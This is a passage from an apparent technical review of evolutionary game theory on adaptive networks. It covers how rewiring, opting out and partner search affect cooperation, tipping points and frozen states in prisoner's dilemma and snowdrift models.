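In the model of Santos and colleagues, the network stays connected, so changing ties quickly cannot isolate the defectors. As long as both strategies exist, at least one tie joins a cooperator and a defector, and one of them may eventually copy the other. Changing ties faster gives cooperators better partners but doesn't end the competition between strategies, which is why the model has a threshold speed but no optimal speed.

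### Frozen and split networks

The model of Fu, Wu and Wang stops as soon as no ties remain between cooperators and defectors. The population can therefore end in full cooperation, in full defection, or with cooperators in one part of the network and defectors in another. There are very many of these split absorbing states, since almost any division of the players into cooperators and defectors is possible.

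A split network has no mechanism that restores its final share of cooperators after a disturbance, unlike the mixed equilibrium of a snowdrift game. If one cooperator became a defector by mistake, there would again be ties between cooperators and defectors, and the competition would resume.

Lee and colleagues also varied the starting share of defectors. At w = 0.1, the final share of cooperators fell gradually as the starting share of defectors rose, then dropped suddenly to zero at a point that depended on u. So there is a tipping point, but below it the population usually ends in a frozen mixture instead of full cooperation. With u = 0.2 and a high w, any starting share of defectors led to full defection. Each result is an average over 50 runs, so near the drop it may combine very different outcomes.

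In a second version of the model, defectors can leave each other too. With probability 1 − w, one of two linked defectors drops the other and links to a random player. If both strategies survive, the population now stops changing only when every remaining link joins two cooperators. The surviving defectors then have no partners and so nobody to copy. If the cooperators die out, the defectors keep exchanging partners forever. Letting defectors move is therefore not enough to make full cooperation and full defection the only end states. The model must also prevent players from becoming isolated.

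A network can split even if there is no game. *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics* (Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2007) studies a model in which each player starts in one of two states at random, and neither state has an advantage. At each step, a player is compared with one of its neighbours. If their states differ, the player replaces this neighbour with a random player in its own state with probability p, and otherwise copies the neighbour's state.

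With four ties per player, the outcome changed at p ≈ 0.38. Below this value, the whole population ended in the same state and nearly everyone remained in one connected network. Above it, the network broke into two large parts with opposite states. Chance alone can therefore bring a whole population to one state when ties change slowly.

The network takes much longer to reach its final state below the critical value than above it. Below it, mixed ties keep appearing and disappearing while the share of each state drifts at random, and the time until one state disappears grows in proportion to the number of players. Above it, the mixed ties vanish in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of players.

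*Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (2011) follows single runs that move back and forth between full cooperation and full defection. In these runs, the network broke up only after defectors had taken over, and it reconnected as cooperators returned. In the model of Fu, Wu and Wang, by contrast, a split protects the remaining cooperators because no defectors can reach them.

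### Predicting the final state

Simulating every combination of u and w takes a long time, so Lee and colleagues compared two ways of calculating the result. Both track average numbers over time instead of individual players.

Pair approximation needs only three equations here, for the number of cooperators, the number of ties between cooperators and the number between defectors. The total number of ties is constant, so the rest must be mixed. To calculate how these numbers change, the method assumes that all cooperators have the same average surroundings, and likewise all defectors. The number of cooperators then changes at the rate

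w × (number of mixed ties) × tanh[α(average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors)/2],

where α is the selection strength.

At α = 30, even a small difference in average payoffs strongly affects who wins a comparison. When u is 0.2, defectors start 2 points ahead, so under the equation they win practically every comparison. In the simulations, payoffs vary from player to player. In the random networks at the start, a cooperator with many cooperating neighbours often meets a defector with few, and cooperators win nearly one comparison in five. This is probably one reason why pair approximation predicts that cooperators die out at much lower values of u than they do in the simulations.

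Approximate master equations track this variety. They group players by strategy, number of ties and number of defecting neighbours, with one equation for each group. Players move to another group when they change strategy, when a neighbour does, or when they gain, lose or redirect a tie. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 50 ties per player, which gives 5,202 equations.

Whether a player copies a neighbour depends on the neighbour's payoff, which depends on the neighbour's other partners. The equations still do not track those partners, so Lee and colleagues use averages instead.

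Even so, the larger set of equations came much closer to the simulations. At u = 0.2 and w = 0.3, it correctly predicted that cooperators would survive, while pair approximation predicted that they would die out. At u = 0.5 and w = 0.1, both methods predicted full defection, but cooperators survived in the simulations. These values lie in a narrow band between the actual boundary and the one the master equations predict.

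The model without a game shows how large such errors can be. Vazquez and colleagues calculated a critical rewiring probability of (μ − 2)/(μ − 1), where μ is the average number of ties. With an average of four ties, this gives 0.67, well above the 0.38 in their simulations. They attribute the difference to correlations between neighbouring ties, which rewiring creates and the calculation leaves out.

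Both of Lee and colleagues' methods also predict a single outcome for each starting point, so they cannot give the probability of each outcome near a tipping point, where runs from the same starting point can end differently by chance.

### Players who differ in their readiness to leave

When Van Segbroeck and colleagues let players differ in their willingness to move ties, they made it the chance that a player joins the contest over a tie at all. For a cooperator with willingness ηC and a defector with willingness ηD, the chance that the cooperator leaves is

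ηCηDp + ηC(1 − ηD),

where p is the cooperator's chance of winning a contest. The first term covers the case in which both players compete. The second covers the case in which only the cooperator does, and therefore leaves without opposition. Reluctant defectors thus make it easier for cooperators to get away.

This formula helps to reconcile the results of the two studies. In the runs where players also copied willingness, the maximum tie speed was 5. The effective speed for cooperators trying to escape defectors was initially about 4, because at the payoffs of Santos and colleagues a cooperator initially leaves a defector in 37 per cent of tie steps, compared with 46 per cent when everybody always competes. This is higher than the average speed of 2.5 suggested by initial willingness values that ranged evenly from 0 to 1. An effective speed of 4 is close to the critical value, and these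 payoffs lie within the range where Van Segbroeck and colleagues saw the usual outcome change from full cooperation to full defection.

They describe the selection for quick reactions in this range (b/c between about 1.9 and 2.25) as an arms race between cooperators and defectors. They measured willingness at the end of each run, counting cooperators only in runs that ended in full cooperation and defectors only in runs that ended in full defection. The figures for cooperators therefore do not show how willingness changed among cooperators in runs that defectors won.

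In *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) let players react to defectors in different ways. Some replace one defecting partner with a random player. Others, the migrants, move to an empty place on a lattice and link to everyone next to it. On each turn, a player may copy a neighbour and then react to its partners, so strategies and ties change at similar speeds.

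When everyone rewired, cooperation reached high levels and sometimes took over completely. When everyone migrated, it died out, even in snowdrift games, where a well-mixed population would keep both strategies. Cooperation did best when migrants made up 10 to 60 per cent of the population, and it then tended to take over even when the payoff from defecting was fairly high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a little migration helps by mixing the population, while too much breaks up the groups that cooperators depend on. All runs started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so they do not show whether these outcomes involve a tipping point.

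### A separate strategy for every tie

In all these models, players treat every partner alike. *Edge Games* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each tie its own strategy on a fixed network. A cooperating tie represents two neighbours who work together, so the cooperating ties determine who has chosen whom.

Every tie belongs to two groups, one at each end, consisting of all the ties of the player there. A cooperating tie pays a cost into both groups. Each group multiplies its contributions by r and divides the result equally among its members, including those that defect. If every player has k ties, switching a tie from defection to cooperation changes its payoff by

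2(r/k − 1) × cost.

The amount a tie gains or loses by cooperating does not depend on what the other ties do, so there can be no tipping point. With k = 8 and a cost of 1, a tie gains 1 by cooperating when r = 12 and loses 0.875 when r = 4.5. All ties end up cooperating if r is greater than k and defecting if r is less than k, whatever share cooperated at the start. If r equals k, neither strategy has an advantage and the share of cooperating ties does not change.

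In this model, each tie's strategy is updated by comparing both strategies directly instead of copying its neighbours, so the network can leave full cooperation or full defection. Wu and colleagues started a network of 400 ties with no cooperation, and at r = 8.1 every tie ended up cooperating.

They then limited how many cooperating ties a player can have. If more than θ of a player's ties cooperate, the group at that player receives nothing, although the cooperating ties still contribute. With k = 8, θ = 4 and r between 8 and 16, the network settles at a mixture with slightly less than half the ties cooperating, because one more cooperating tie could push a player over the limit. When r is above 16, some players exceed their limit, and the share of ties that cooperated at the start determines which mixture the network reaches, rather than whether it reaches full cooperation or full defection.

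Carro, Vazquez and colleagues (2014), in *Fragmentation transition in a coevolving network with link-state dynamics*, also put the states on the ties, but without payoffs. Each tie adopts the state of the majority of its neighbouring ties, and ties that conflict with their neighbours can be rewired. Without rewiring, large networks get stuck in disorder. With rewiring, networks end either in one piece with all ties in the same state or in two pieces with opposite states. Carro and colleagues compared networks of different sizes and found that large ones always split. Small networks with slow rewiring showed apparent bistability, with both endings occurring under the same conditions.

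## Leaving partners who defect: a stable mixture

In the donation game, cooperators and defectors can persist together in a stable mixture if players deal with one partner at a time and leave anyone who defects. Full defection is also stable, so the population is bistable, but with this mixture as the second stable state instead of full cooperation.

Researchers call this mechanism opting out or conditional dissociation. A player who cooperates and responds to defection only by leaving is playing "out-for-tat".

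### The balance of pairs

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A simple rule of direct reciprocity*, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, start from the idea that everybody prefers a cooperator as a partner. Each player in a large population has one partner per round. Two cooperators want to stay together, and they do so with probability ρ, since outside events sometimes separate them. Every other pair separates after one round, because at least one player wants to leave. Single players then pair up at random. (Zhang and colleagues use ρ for the probability of separation, which is 1 − ρ here.)

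Let x be the share of cooperators, and let z be the share of the population who are cooperators with a defecting partner. Then x − z are cooperators with a cooperating partner, and ρ(x − z) of them keep that partner. The single players consist of x − ρ(x − z) cooperators and 1 − x defectors. If the numbers of each kind of pair have settled down, random matching must reproduce the same z:

z = [x − ρ(x − z)](1 − x) / [1 − ρ(x − z)],

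which simplifies to

ρz² + (1 − ρ)z = (1 − ρ)x(1 − x).

Each mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, so z is also the share of the population who are defectors with a cooperating partner. The average payoffs per round are

f = b(x − z)/x − c for cooperators and g = bz/(1 − x) for defectors.

Subtracting gives

f − g = br − c, where r = 1 − z/[x(1 − x)].

Here r is the assortment, the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. It is zero if pairs form at random every round. With lasting pairs it is positive in any mixed population but falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

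When cooperators are rare, nearly all their partners are defectors, so they lose c and get nothing in return. Full defection is therefore stable for every ρ below 1.

When defectors are rare, nearly all players without a partner are cooperators whose last partnership happened to end. At ρ = 0.9, one cooperator in ten is looking for a partner in any round, more than enough for each of a few defectors to exploit a new one every round. These defectors earn b per round, while cooperators earn b − c. Full cooperation is therefore unstable, however long cooperating pairs last.

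Between these extremes, cooperators may do better. Setting br = c and using the balance of pairs gives

x(1 − x) = bc(1 − ρ) / [ρ(b − c)²].

If ρ is high enough, this has two solutions, which add up to 1. The lower one is the tipping point and the higher one is the stable mixture.

### An example with ten-round partnerships

With ρ = 0.9, a pair of cooperators lasts ten rounds on average. The table shows what happens when b = 3 and c = 1.

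| Share of cooperators | Chance a cooperator's partner cooperates | Chance a defector's partner cooperates | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 7% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 76% | 24% | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 96% | 72% | 1.89 | 2.15 |

Cooperators earn slightly more than defectors when they make up 10 per cent of the population, much more at 50 per cent and less at 95 per cent. The tipping point is at 9.2 per cent cooperators and the stable mixture is at 90.8 per cent. In the mixture both strategies earn 1.82, compared with 2 if everybody cooperated.

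The mixture is stable because defectors find it harder to meet cooperators when more of the single players are defectors. Their payoff therefore falls when their number grows and rises when it shrinks. When defectors are only 5 per cent of the population, they make up 28 per cent of the single players.

### When pairs of cooperators last very long

| ρ | Average length of a cooperating pair | Tipping point | Stable mixture |
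|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 rounds | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 0.08% | 99.92% |

At ρ = 0.75 the tipping point and the mixture coincide, so a small loss of cooperators leads to full defection. Below that value, every population ends in full defection. As ρ approaches 1, the tipping point approaches 0 and the mixture approaches full cooperation. Each is then about bc(1 − ρ)/(b − c)² from its limit.

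Even in this limit, the few remaining defectors earn as much as everyone else. The share of cooperators among single players in the mixture tends to (b − c)/b, or two thirds here, so a defector exploits someone in two rounds out of three and earns 2 per round on average. Defectors run out of cooperators to exploit only at ρ = 1, because cooperators who find each other then never return to the pool. In that case, any positive share of cooperators in a very large population is enough to reach full cooperation.

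These results assume that pairs reach equilibrium before strategies change. Equilibrium takes longer to reach when partnerships last longer, so a simulation at ρ = 0.99 needs hundreds of rounds between strategy changes to match the table.

A small population can easily look fully cooperative. With 100 players and ρ = 0.99, the mixture given by the formula contains less than one defector. A lone defector always has a partner, because the other 99 players cannot all pair with one another, and it earns 3 per round. Two defectors are paired with each other about half the time, so they earn about 1.5 each, less than the cooperators. The population will therefore usually contain very few defectors, and chance can remove the last of them. Without mutation, the population then stays at full cooperation, even though a new defector would earn more than anyone else.

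### Published conditions

The condition for a stable mixture in the donation game is

1/(1 − ρ) > [(b + c)/(b − c)]²,

where the left side is the average length of a cooperating pair. *Defectors’ intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* credits this condition to Křivan and Cressman, who solved the two-player game for any payoffs and any expected partnership lengths. The required length rises steeply as cooperation becomes less valuable. Pairs must last more than 4 rounds if b/c is 3, more than 9 if it is 2, and more than 25 if it is 1.5.

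Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, give a condition for any prisoner's dilemma:

√ρ > {√[(R − S)(P − S)] + √[(T − R)(T − P)]} / (T − S).

In this model, players die with probability 1 − δ per period, and newcomers copy existing strategies in proportion to payoffs. Two cooperators stay together only while both survive, so ρ = δ². The main example has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which is the donation game above with 1 added to every payoff. With these payoffs, the condition requires an expected lifetime of more than about 7.5 periods.

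Izquierdo and colleagues also allowed players to choose whom to leave. Each strategy specifies whether to cooperate or defect, and whether to stay or leave after each of the partner's two possible actions, so there are eight strategies. They proved that staying with cooperators and leaving defectors is always advantageous, so it is reasonable to assume that everyone does this. In one simulation that began with cooperators who never leave, defectors spread by staying with them and exploiting them. As these cooperators disappeared, out-for-tat players took over.

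The simulations had 400 players and a mutation rate of 5 per cent. With an expected lifetime of 5 periods, cooperation almost vanished whatever the starting state. With 50 periods, every run reached a high level of cooperation. With 20 periods, runs reached either high or low cooperation and sometimes switched between the two. The predicted share of cooperating pairs at this lifetime is 86 per cent when mutation is negligible, but the simulated average was 68 per cent.

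Mutation also explains why full defection stopped being an end state at long lifetimes. The bistable range ended at a lifetime of 38 periods with a mutation rate of 5 per cent, and at 182 periods with a rate of 1 per cent. The formula for two strategies gives tipping points of 4.3 and 0.8 per cent cooperators at these lifetimes, respectively, each slightly below the mutation rate. Mutation was probably supplying enough cooperators to carry the population past the tipping point. With a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent, full defection remained an end state even at a lifetime of 1,000 periods.

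### The supply of single cooperators

Full cooperation is stable in other models in which players respond to defection. They differ mainly in what happens to a defector after a partner stops tolerating the defection.

In the repeated donation game from the first section, players cannot leave their partners, and the tipping point is about 6 per cent for b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.9. Letting players leave raises the tipping point to 9.2 per cent and replaces full cooperation with the stable mixture, because a defector can then leave a partner who has stopped cooperating.

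When ties change fast and payoffs are summed, each tie a defector loses lowers its payoff. In the pair model everyone always has exactly one partner, so a defector loses nothing when its partner leaves. The pair model is therefore closer to the fast-tie model with averaged payoffs, which can also have a stable mixture.

Making partners harder to find can restore full cooperation. Suppose a single player finds a partner with probability m per round and earns nothing while waiting. A rare defector is single again after every round and earns bm on average. A cooperator searches only after a long partnership ends. Comparing their payoffs shows that full cooperation is stable if

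m < [b − c − b(1 − ρ)] / (bρ).

With b = 3, c = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this means m is below 0.63, so a modest delay is enough to make both full cooperation and full defection stable. Izquierdo and colleagues likewise found that delays do not undermine cooperation, since defectors separate more often and so lose more from the delays.

The income of a player without a partner also affects the outcome. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb gave both players a fixed payoff per period after their partnership ended. Cooperation benefited if this payoff was neither too high nor too low, and for some values defectors and conditional cooperators formed a stable mixture. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022), players who opted out received a safe income and avoided mutual retaliation, and voluntary participation led to almost full cooperation.

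### Partners who begin by defecting

Players can also create a delay themselves. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, describe a strategy that defects in the first round of a partnership, then cooperates, and leaves if the partner defects in a later round. They follow earlier work in calling the first round a trust-building phase, although partners build trust by staying together after it.

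Suppose everybody does this and each pair survives a round with probability ρ. The average payoff is ρ(b − c), because new pairs earn nothing in their first round. A player who always defects earns nothing in the first round with each new partner and b in the second, if the pair survives, for an average of ρb/(1 + ρ). With b = 3, c = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the payoffs are 1.8 and 1.42, so defectors cannot invade. The population's average payoff is close to the mixture's 1.82. If b/c is 2 or less, one round of defection is never enough to deter defectors, and the trust-building phase must be longer.

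This strategy also destabilises the mixture because, as Izquierdo and colleagues point out, it can invade the defectors' share. It does as well as a defector against the other players, but two players who use it go on to cooperate with each other. The mixture is therefore stable only if players are limited to strategies too simple for such behaviour.

When strategies are unrestricted, no finite combination of them can resist invasion forever. Graser and colleagues prove that a harmless mutant can always make it possible for a harmful one to invade. For example, in a population that punishes defection by leaving, mutants that cannot leave do as well as the other players while everyone cooperates. If these mutants become common by chance, defectors can take over.

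Full defection is vulnerable in the same way. Players who defect and always leave do no worse than other defectors. If they take over, the trust-building strategy can spread, because nobody stays long enough to exploit it. In simulations with 100 players, populations escaped from full defection sooner when leaving was possible. Average cooperation was 42 per cent higher with the option to leave than without it, across the benefits and partnership lengths that Graser and colleagues tested. That average comes from populations that repeatedly gained and lost cooperation, so it is not the cooperation level of a stable mixture.

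### A test with students

Zhang and colleagues tested the pair model on 264 students, who played a game equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1. The computer ended each partnership with probability 1/6 per round, and in three of the five groups either player could also end it. In those three groups, cooperation averaged 56 per cent in the first ten rounds and 58 per cent in rounds 51 to 60. In a group whose players could not leave, it rose from 64 to 80 per cent. In a group whose players got a new partner every round, it fell from 39 to 28 per cent.

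The steady level in the three groups fits a stable mixture, but the model predicts 82 per cent cooperators. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to players who stayed with defectors and sometimes answered defection with defection. A larger problem is that the model has no stable mixture at the rates at which players actually ended pairs. They ended 10 per cent of the pairs in which both had cooperated, so such a pair survived a round with probability 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, exactly the value at which the mixture disappears even if everyone leaves defectors immediately. Players ended only 56 per cent of mixed pairs and 67 per cent of pairs of defectors. At these rates, assortment in a population of fixed cooperators and defectors never exceeds about 0.2, and cooperation needs assortment above c/b, or one third.

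The model would therefore predict full defection. Something other than leaving must have supported cooperation, most likely the students' habit of answering defection with defection. The experiment didn't vary the initial level of cooperation, so it could not reveal a tipping point.

### Players who learn

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) replaced copying with learning from experience. Each player is a program with its own probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after every episode in the direction that brought higher rewards. In the basic version an episode has two rounds, and partners stay together for the second only if both cooperated in the first.

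Cooperating costs c in each round. Its only reward is the chance to keep a partner who has just cooperated, and this is worth something only if that partner is likelier to cooperate than a new one. The average advantage of cooperating over an episode is

b × V − 2c,

where V is the variance of the players' cooperation probabilities. If all players are equally cooperative, V is zero and leaving achieves nothing. This is why full cooperation cannot sustain itself here, much as assortment disappears near full cooperation in the pair model. The average equations predict that if V is large enough at the start, cooperation increases but stops short of full cooperation.

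A variance of probabilities cannot exceed 1/4, so the advantage can be positive only if b > 8c. The paper states the condition as b > 4c, which doesn't follow from its formula. Longer episodes loosen this requirement, because a good partner can then be worth more.

In simulations with 1,000 learners, b = 3 and c = 0.1, two clusters formed, one close to always cooperating and one close to always defecting. If partners always stayed together or always separated, defection took over. The starting variance was 0.05, below the 0.067 that the formula requires, so random differences in the players' experiences probably added the remaining variance. Other runs support this explanation. When all players began with a cooperation probability of one half, a higher learning rate, which gives individual experiences more weight, allowed a cooperative cluster to form.

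The published distributions are averages over 30 runs, but they probably do not mix runs that ended in different pure states, because they closely match an equation for a single large population in which both clusters exist at once. The equation can also have more than one long-run solution, so the final cluster sizes may depend on how the population starts.

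## Defectors who search for new partners

In many of the models so far, adaptive ties help cooperators because defectors lose partners. In *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, by Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, only defectors can drop partners, and they can drop only other defectors. A defector can therefore leave an unprofitable partner and look for someone to exploit, while a cooperator has to keep every partner. Most large populations still reach full cooperation or, more often, stop just short of it, even though this rule ought to help defectors. The other populations end in full defection.

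### The rules and the main result

The game is the mild prisoner's dilemma that Nowak and May used on the lattice (R = 1 and S = 0), except that two defectors get 0.1 each instead of 0. As on the lattice, players add up their payoffs over all their ties. Then all players update at the same time, each copying their highest-earning partner if that partner earned more than they did.

A player is unsatisfied if a partner has a higher payoff. An unsatisfied defector drops each defecting partner with probability p and links to a random player instead. At p = 0 the network is fixed, and at p = 1 links change as fast as strategies.

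The table shows the average share of cooperators after 300 steps. Each figure comes from ten random starts with 10,000 players, 60 per cent of them cooperators.

| T | Four ties, fixed | Four ties, p = 1 | Eight ties, fixed | Eight ties, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 87% | 94.7% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1.35 | 59% | 92.0% | 58% | 98.8% |
| 1.55 | 31% | 90.0% | 38% | 98.8% |
| 1.75 | 9% | 88.5% | 3% | 98.3% |
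| 1.95 | 4% | 88.9% | 1% | 96.2% |

As T rises, cooperation nearly disappears on fixed networks but hardly changes on adaptive ones. With eight ties, none of the ten runs on adaptive networks can have ended in full defection, because a single such run would have limited the average to 90 per cent, and the averages are higher than that. With four ties and T at 1.75 or more, the averages are low enough that a run could have ended that way.

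### Why searching helps cooperators

Under these rules, a successful defector often loses its income because its partners copy it. At T = 1.75, a defector with eight cooperating partners earns 14. If none of them has a partner with a higher payoff, they all become defectors, and the original defector earns at most 0.8 in the next step. The new defectors can also cut their links to it. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2007) describes this as the victims running away from a role model.

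The new defectors then search for partners at random. A defector that links to a cooperator with a low payoff may gain a partner to exploit. If the cooperator has a higher payoff than the defector's other partners, however, the defector copies it and starts cooperating. The original cooperator then has another cooperating partner and earns 1 more per step.

A player who keeps cooperating never loses a tie, because only ties between defectors break. Searchers are as likely to find a poorly connected player as a well-connected one, so the players with the most ties are mainly those who have cooperated the longest while others were searching. When p = 1 and nearly everyone defects, almost every tie moves in each step, and each player receives about four new ones. A player who keeps cooperating through such a period can gain dozens of ties within about ten steps.

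Zimmermann and colleagues call the cooperator with the most ties the leader. At T = 1.75, with eight ties per player on average, the leader had about 57 ties, all to cooperators, and earned about 57. The richest defector had 13 ties and earned about 23. The leader had 26 ties at T = 1.15 and 72 at T = 1.95. A higher T makes defectors richer, so leaders need more ties to earn more than they do.

Unlike on the lattice, cooperation here does not depend on compact clusters. In a random network, a player's partners rarely have ties to one another, and this changes little as the network adapts. In *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel also tried a version in which searchers chose a partner's partner 1 per cent of the time. Ties between a player's partners became about a hundred times as common, but most other results stayed the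 same.

### Frozen just short of full cooperation

The population stops changing when two conditions hold. No two defectors have a tie, so nobody searches. And whenever a cooperator i has a defecting partner d, the richest partner of i is another cooperator, j, with

payoff of j > payoff of d ≥ payoff of i.

The first inequality means that i copies j and so keeps cooperating. The second means that d has no reason to copy i. Eguíluz and colleagues call the remaining defectors "exploiters" and use "conformists" for cooperators who copy richer cooperators. Conformists make up most of the population.

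The first inequality is hard to satisfy, as the defector earning 14 shows. Each of its eight partners must have a tie to a cooperator who earns at least 15. In a random network with eight ties per player on average, only about one player in 58 has 15 or more ties. If each partner had eight ties, the chance that all eight partners had such a neighbour would be only about 1 in 200,000, even if everyone else cooperated. The chance is much higher when the network has leaders with dozens of ties.

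In the frozen state, defectors earn more on average than cooperators. At T = 1.75, an exploiter with eight ties earns 14, while an average cooperator earns about 8. Cooperation survives because players copy their richest partner, and a few cooperators earn far more than any defector. Under the replicator equation, which compares the average payoffs of the two strategies, defection would spread.

As in the split networks of Fu, Wu and Wang's model, nothing restores a particular share of cooperators after a disturbance. A huge number of arrangements meet the two conditions, including full cooperation, and any of them lasts. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the final number of defectors depends on the initial state. If one conformist switched to defection, it might copy a richer cooperator and switch back in the next step, or it might become another exploiter, and the population would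 freeze again with one more defector.

*Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, a review from 2007, asks whether the different roles are a lasting division of labour or temporary differences that became permanent when the network froze. The rules support the second interpretation, since no player can gain or lose a tie once the defectors stop searching. Eguíluz and colleagues also found that players changed roles before the network froze, and that similar roles emerged when everyone started with the same number of ties. But the network could freeze with exploiters in it only if some cooperators were richer than the exploiters.

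### Full defection

If the last cooperator disappears, the defectors keep searching for partners forever but have no cooperators to copy. This state is stable against a single cooperator. The cooperator earns nothing from its defecting partners, while each of them earns at least T, so the cooperator switches to defection in the next step. A small group of cooperators can survive and spread if its members are connected in the right way. Suppose one cooperator has four cooperating partners and everyone has eight ties. The central cooperator earns 4. At T = 1.75, a defector with one partner in the group earns 1.75 from that partner and 0.1 from each of its seven other partners, or 2.45 in total. All eight of the central cooperator's partners therefore copy it, so the four cooperators keep cooperating and the four defectors switch to cooperation.

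The arrangement of the cooperators can matter as much as their number. In one run by Eguíluz and colleagues, with T = 1.7, the network stayed fixed for the first 200 steps and cooperation fell to a low level. They then allowed ties to change, with p = 1, and the population reached a highly cooperative frozen state. The few cooperators left at step 200 had already survived next to defectors, and a random selection of the same size would mostly fail to do so.

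### The starting share and the size of the population

Zimmermann and colleagues report that cooperation needs a large enough starting share of cooperators, and that 60 per cent was enough for the networks they studied. Lower shares made full defection more likely. They argue that cooperation spreads only if cooperators earn more on average than defectors. A random start cannot meet this condition, because both strategies then have the same mix of partners and defectors earn more at any share. At T = 1.75 and 60 per cent cooperators, cooperators earn 4.8 on average and defectors 8.7. More likely, a low starting share leaves fewer groups in which a well-connected cooperator can survive the first few steps.

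The effect of population size supports this. With T = 1.6, p = 0.01 and the usual 60 per cent cooperators at the start, Eguíluz and colleagues found that 80 per cent of runs with 1,000 players ended in full defection, but only 6 per cent of runs with 10,000 players. If a large population behaves like ten separate populations of 1,000, and cooperation succeeds if it survives in any of them, the chance of full defection is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. This is close to the observed 6 per cent, given that estimates from 100 runs can be off by several percentage points.

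If this explanation is correct, the model has no fixed tipping point. Even a low starting share of cooperators would succeed in a large enough population, because a surviving group of cooperators would form somewhere. If there were a fixed tipping point, a larger population that started below it would be more likely to end in full defection. Running the model from 20 per cent cooperators with increasing numbers of players would test which of these happens.

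Runs that end in full defection also complicate the published comparisons of different values of p. *Coevolutionary games* reports that both slow and fast searching are highly effective, and that p = 0.01 is enough for almost complete cooperation at every T between 1 and 2. However, the averages that Zimmermann and colleagues plotted for each p exclude runs that ended in full defection. In the example with 1,000 players, if the successful runs averaged 95 per cent cooperators, the average over all runs would be only 19 per cent.

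The value of p therefore seems to have little effect on the level of cooperation in successful runs, but it may greatly affect how many runs succeed. It also affects how long a run takes to freeze, which with 10,000 players was about 1,000 steps at p = 0.01 and about ten at p = 1.

### When a leader defects

Before the network freezes, a searching defector may link to a leader. If the leader is richer, the defector starts cooperating. If the defector is richer, the leader may copy it, and the leader's followers then copy the leader.

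Zimmermann and colleagues tested what happens after the network freezes by forcing the leader to defect in a run with T = 1.75 and p = 0.05. A leader with 57 cooperating partners would earn almost 100 in the next step. That would be more than any of their other partners earned, so all 57 would start defecting at once. The former leader would then earn less than 6, but by then its partners would be exploiting their own partners, and defection would keep spreading.

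In the test, the share of cooperators swung widely before the network froze again in a highly cooperative state. Eguíluz and colleagues saw a similar recovery at T = 1.7 and p = 1. Switching an ordinary player usually caused only a short disturbance.

Cooperation can recover if at least one well-connected cooperator survives. The many new defectors search for partners, and those who find this cooperator copy it. In one run at T = 1.75 and p = 0.05, nearly everyone was defecting by about step 150, but a rich leader remained, and cooperation was rising again by about step 200.

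A high p and a high T together make large swings more likely, but they do not necessarily lead to lasting defection. In *Cooperation in an Adaptive Network*, Zimmermann, Eguíluz and colleagues (2000) found that a slight disturbance under these conditions could send the population back and forth between nearly full defection and full cooperation. The published example of a permanent collapse has a high T (1.75) but a low p (0.01). Full defection was rare at high p if the starting share of cooperators was large, probably because fast searching brings new partners to the surviving leaders sooner.

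The size of the cascades may depend on everyone revising their strategy at the same time. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* points out that if players revise in random order, only some of a defecting hub's partners copy it at first. Their defection lowers the hub's payoff, which gives the other partners less reason to copy it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the average level of cooperation was much the same when players revised in random order, but that comparison did not cover cascade size.

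Occasional random switches of strategy can also start cascades. Cooperation survived a low rate of switching for nearly every T between 1 and 2, because the network usually had time to recover before another leader switched. Higher rates made full defection more likely, and the population ended in full defection when T was above a critical value that depended on the rate.

*Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* explains why its populations can return from full defection. In each step, a random player leaves and a newcomer arrives, usually copying an existing player's strategy. Newcomers are more likely to copy players with higher payoffs, but selection is weak enough that they may copy even a lone cooperator. If the two cooperators then form a tie, they earn more than defectors who have no cooperating partners, and cooperation can spread. When players instead copy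 their richest partner, a lone cooperator surrounded by defectors switches to defection before this can happen.

Newcomers also link to each partner of the player they copy with probability q. The simulations had 100 players, b/c = 3 and one random strategy change per 10,000 newcomers. At q = 0.75, cooperators formed dense networks that defectors could invade. At q = 0.6, they formed several separate groups, and switches between full cooperation and full defection were about a hundred times rarer. The separate groups made it harder for defection to spread, but players had fewer ties and the population earned less in total.

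## Rewiring towards the more successful strategy

In one snowdrift game on an adaptive network, the population stays close to full cooperation for long periods, suddenly falls into widespread defection and then recovers. Full cooperation is unstable in this model, although a run observed during a cooperative period would look as if it had reached a stable state. Zschaler and colleagues reproduced the cycles with three deterministic equations, so chance alone does not explain the cycles.

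### Who keeps the tie

The model has 100,000 players and a million ties, so players have 20 partners on average. They play the snowdrift game from the first section, with b = 1 and c = 0.8 (R = 0.6, S = 0.2, T = 1 and P = 0), and add up their payoffs over all their ties.

Each step begins with a randomly chosen tie between two players. With probability p, one of them keeps the tie and moves its other end to a random member of the population. Otherwise, one copies the other's strategy. The Fermi function gives the probability of which player keeps the tie or is copied, by comparing the average payoff of all cooperators with that of all defectors, rather than the two players' own payoffs.

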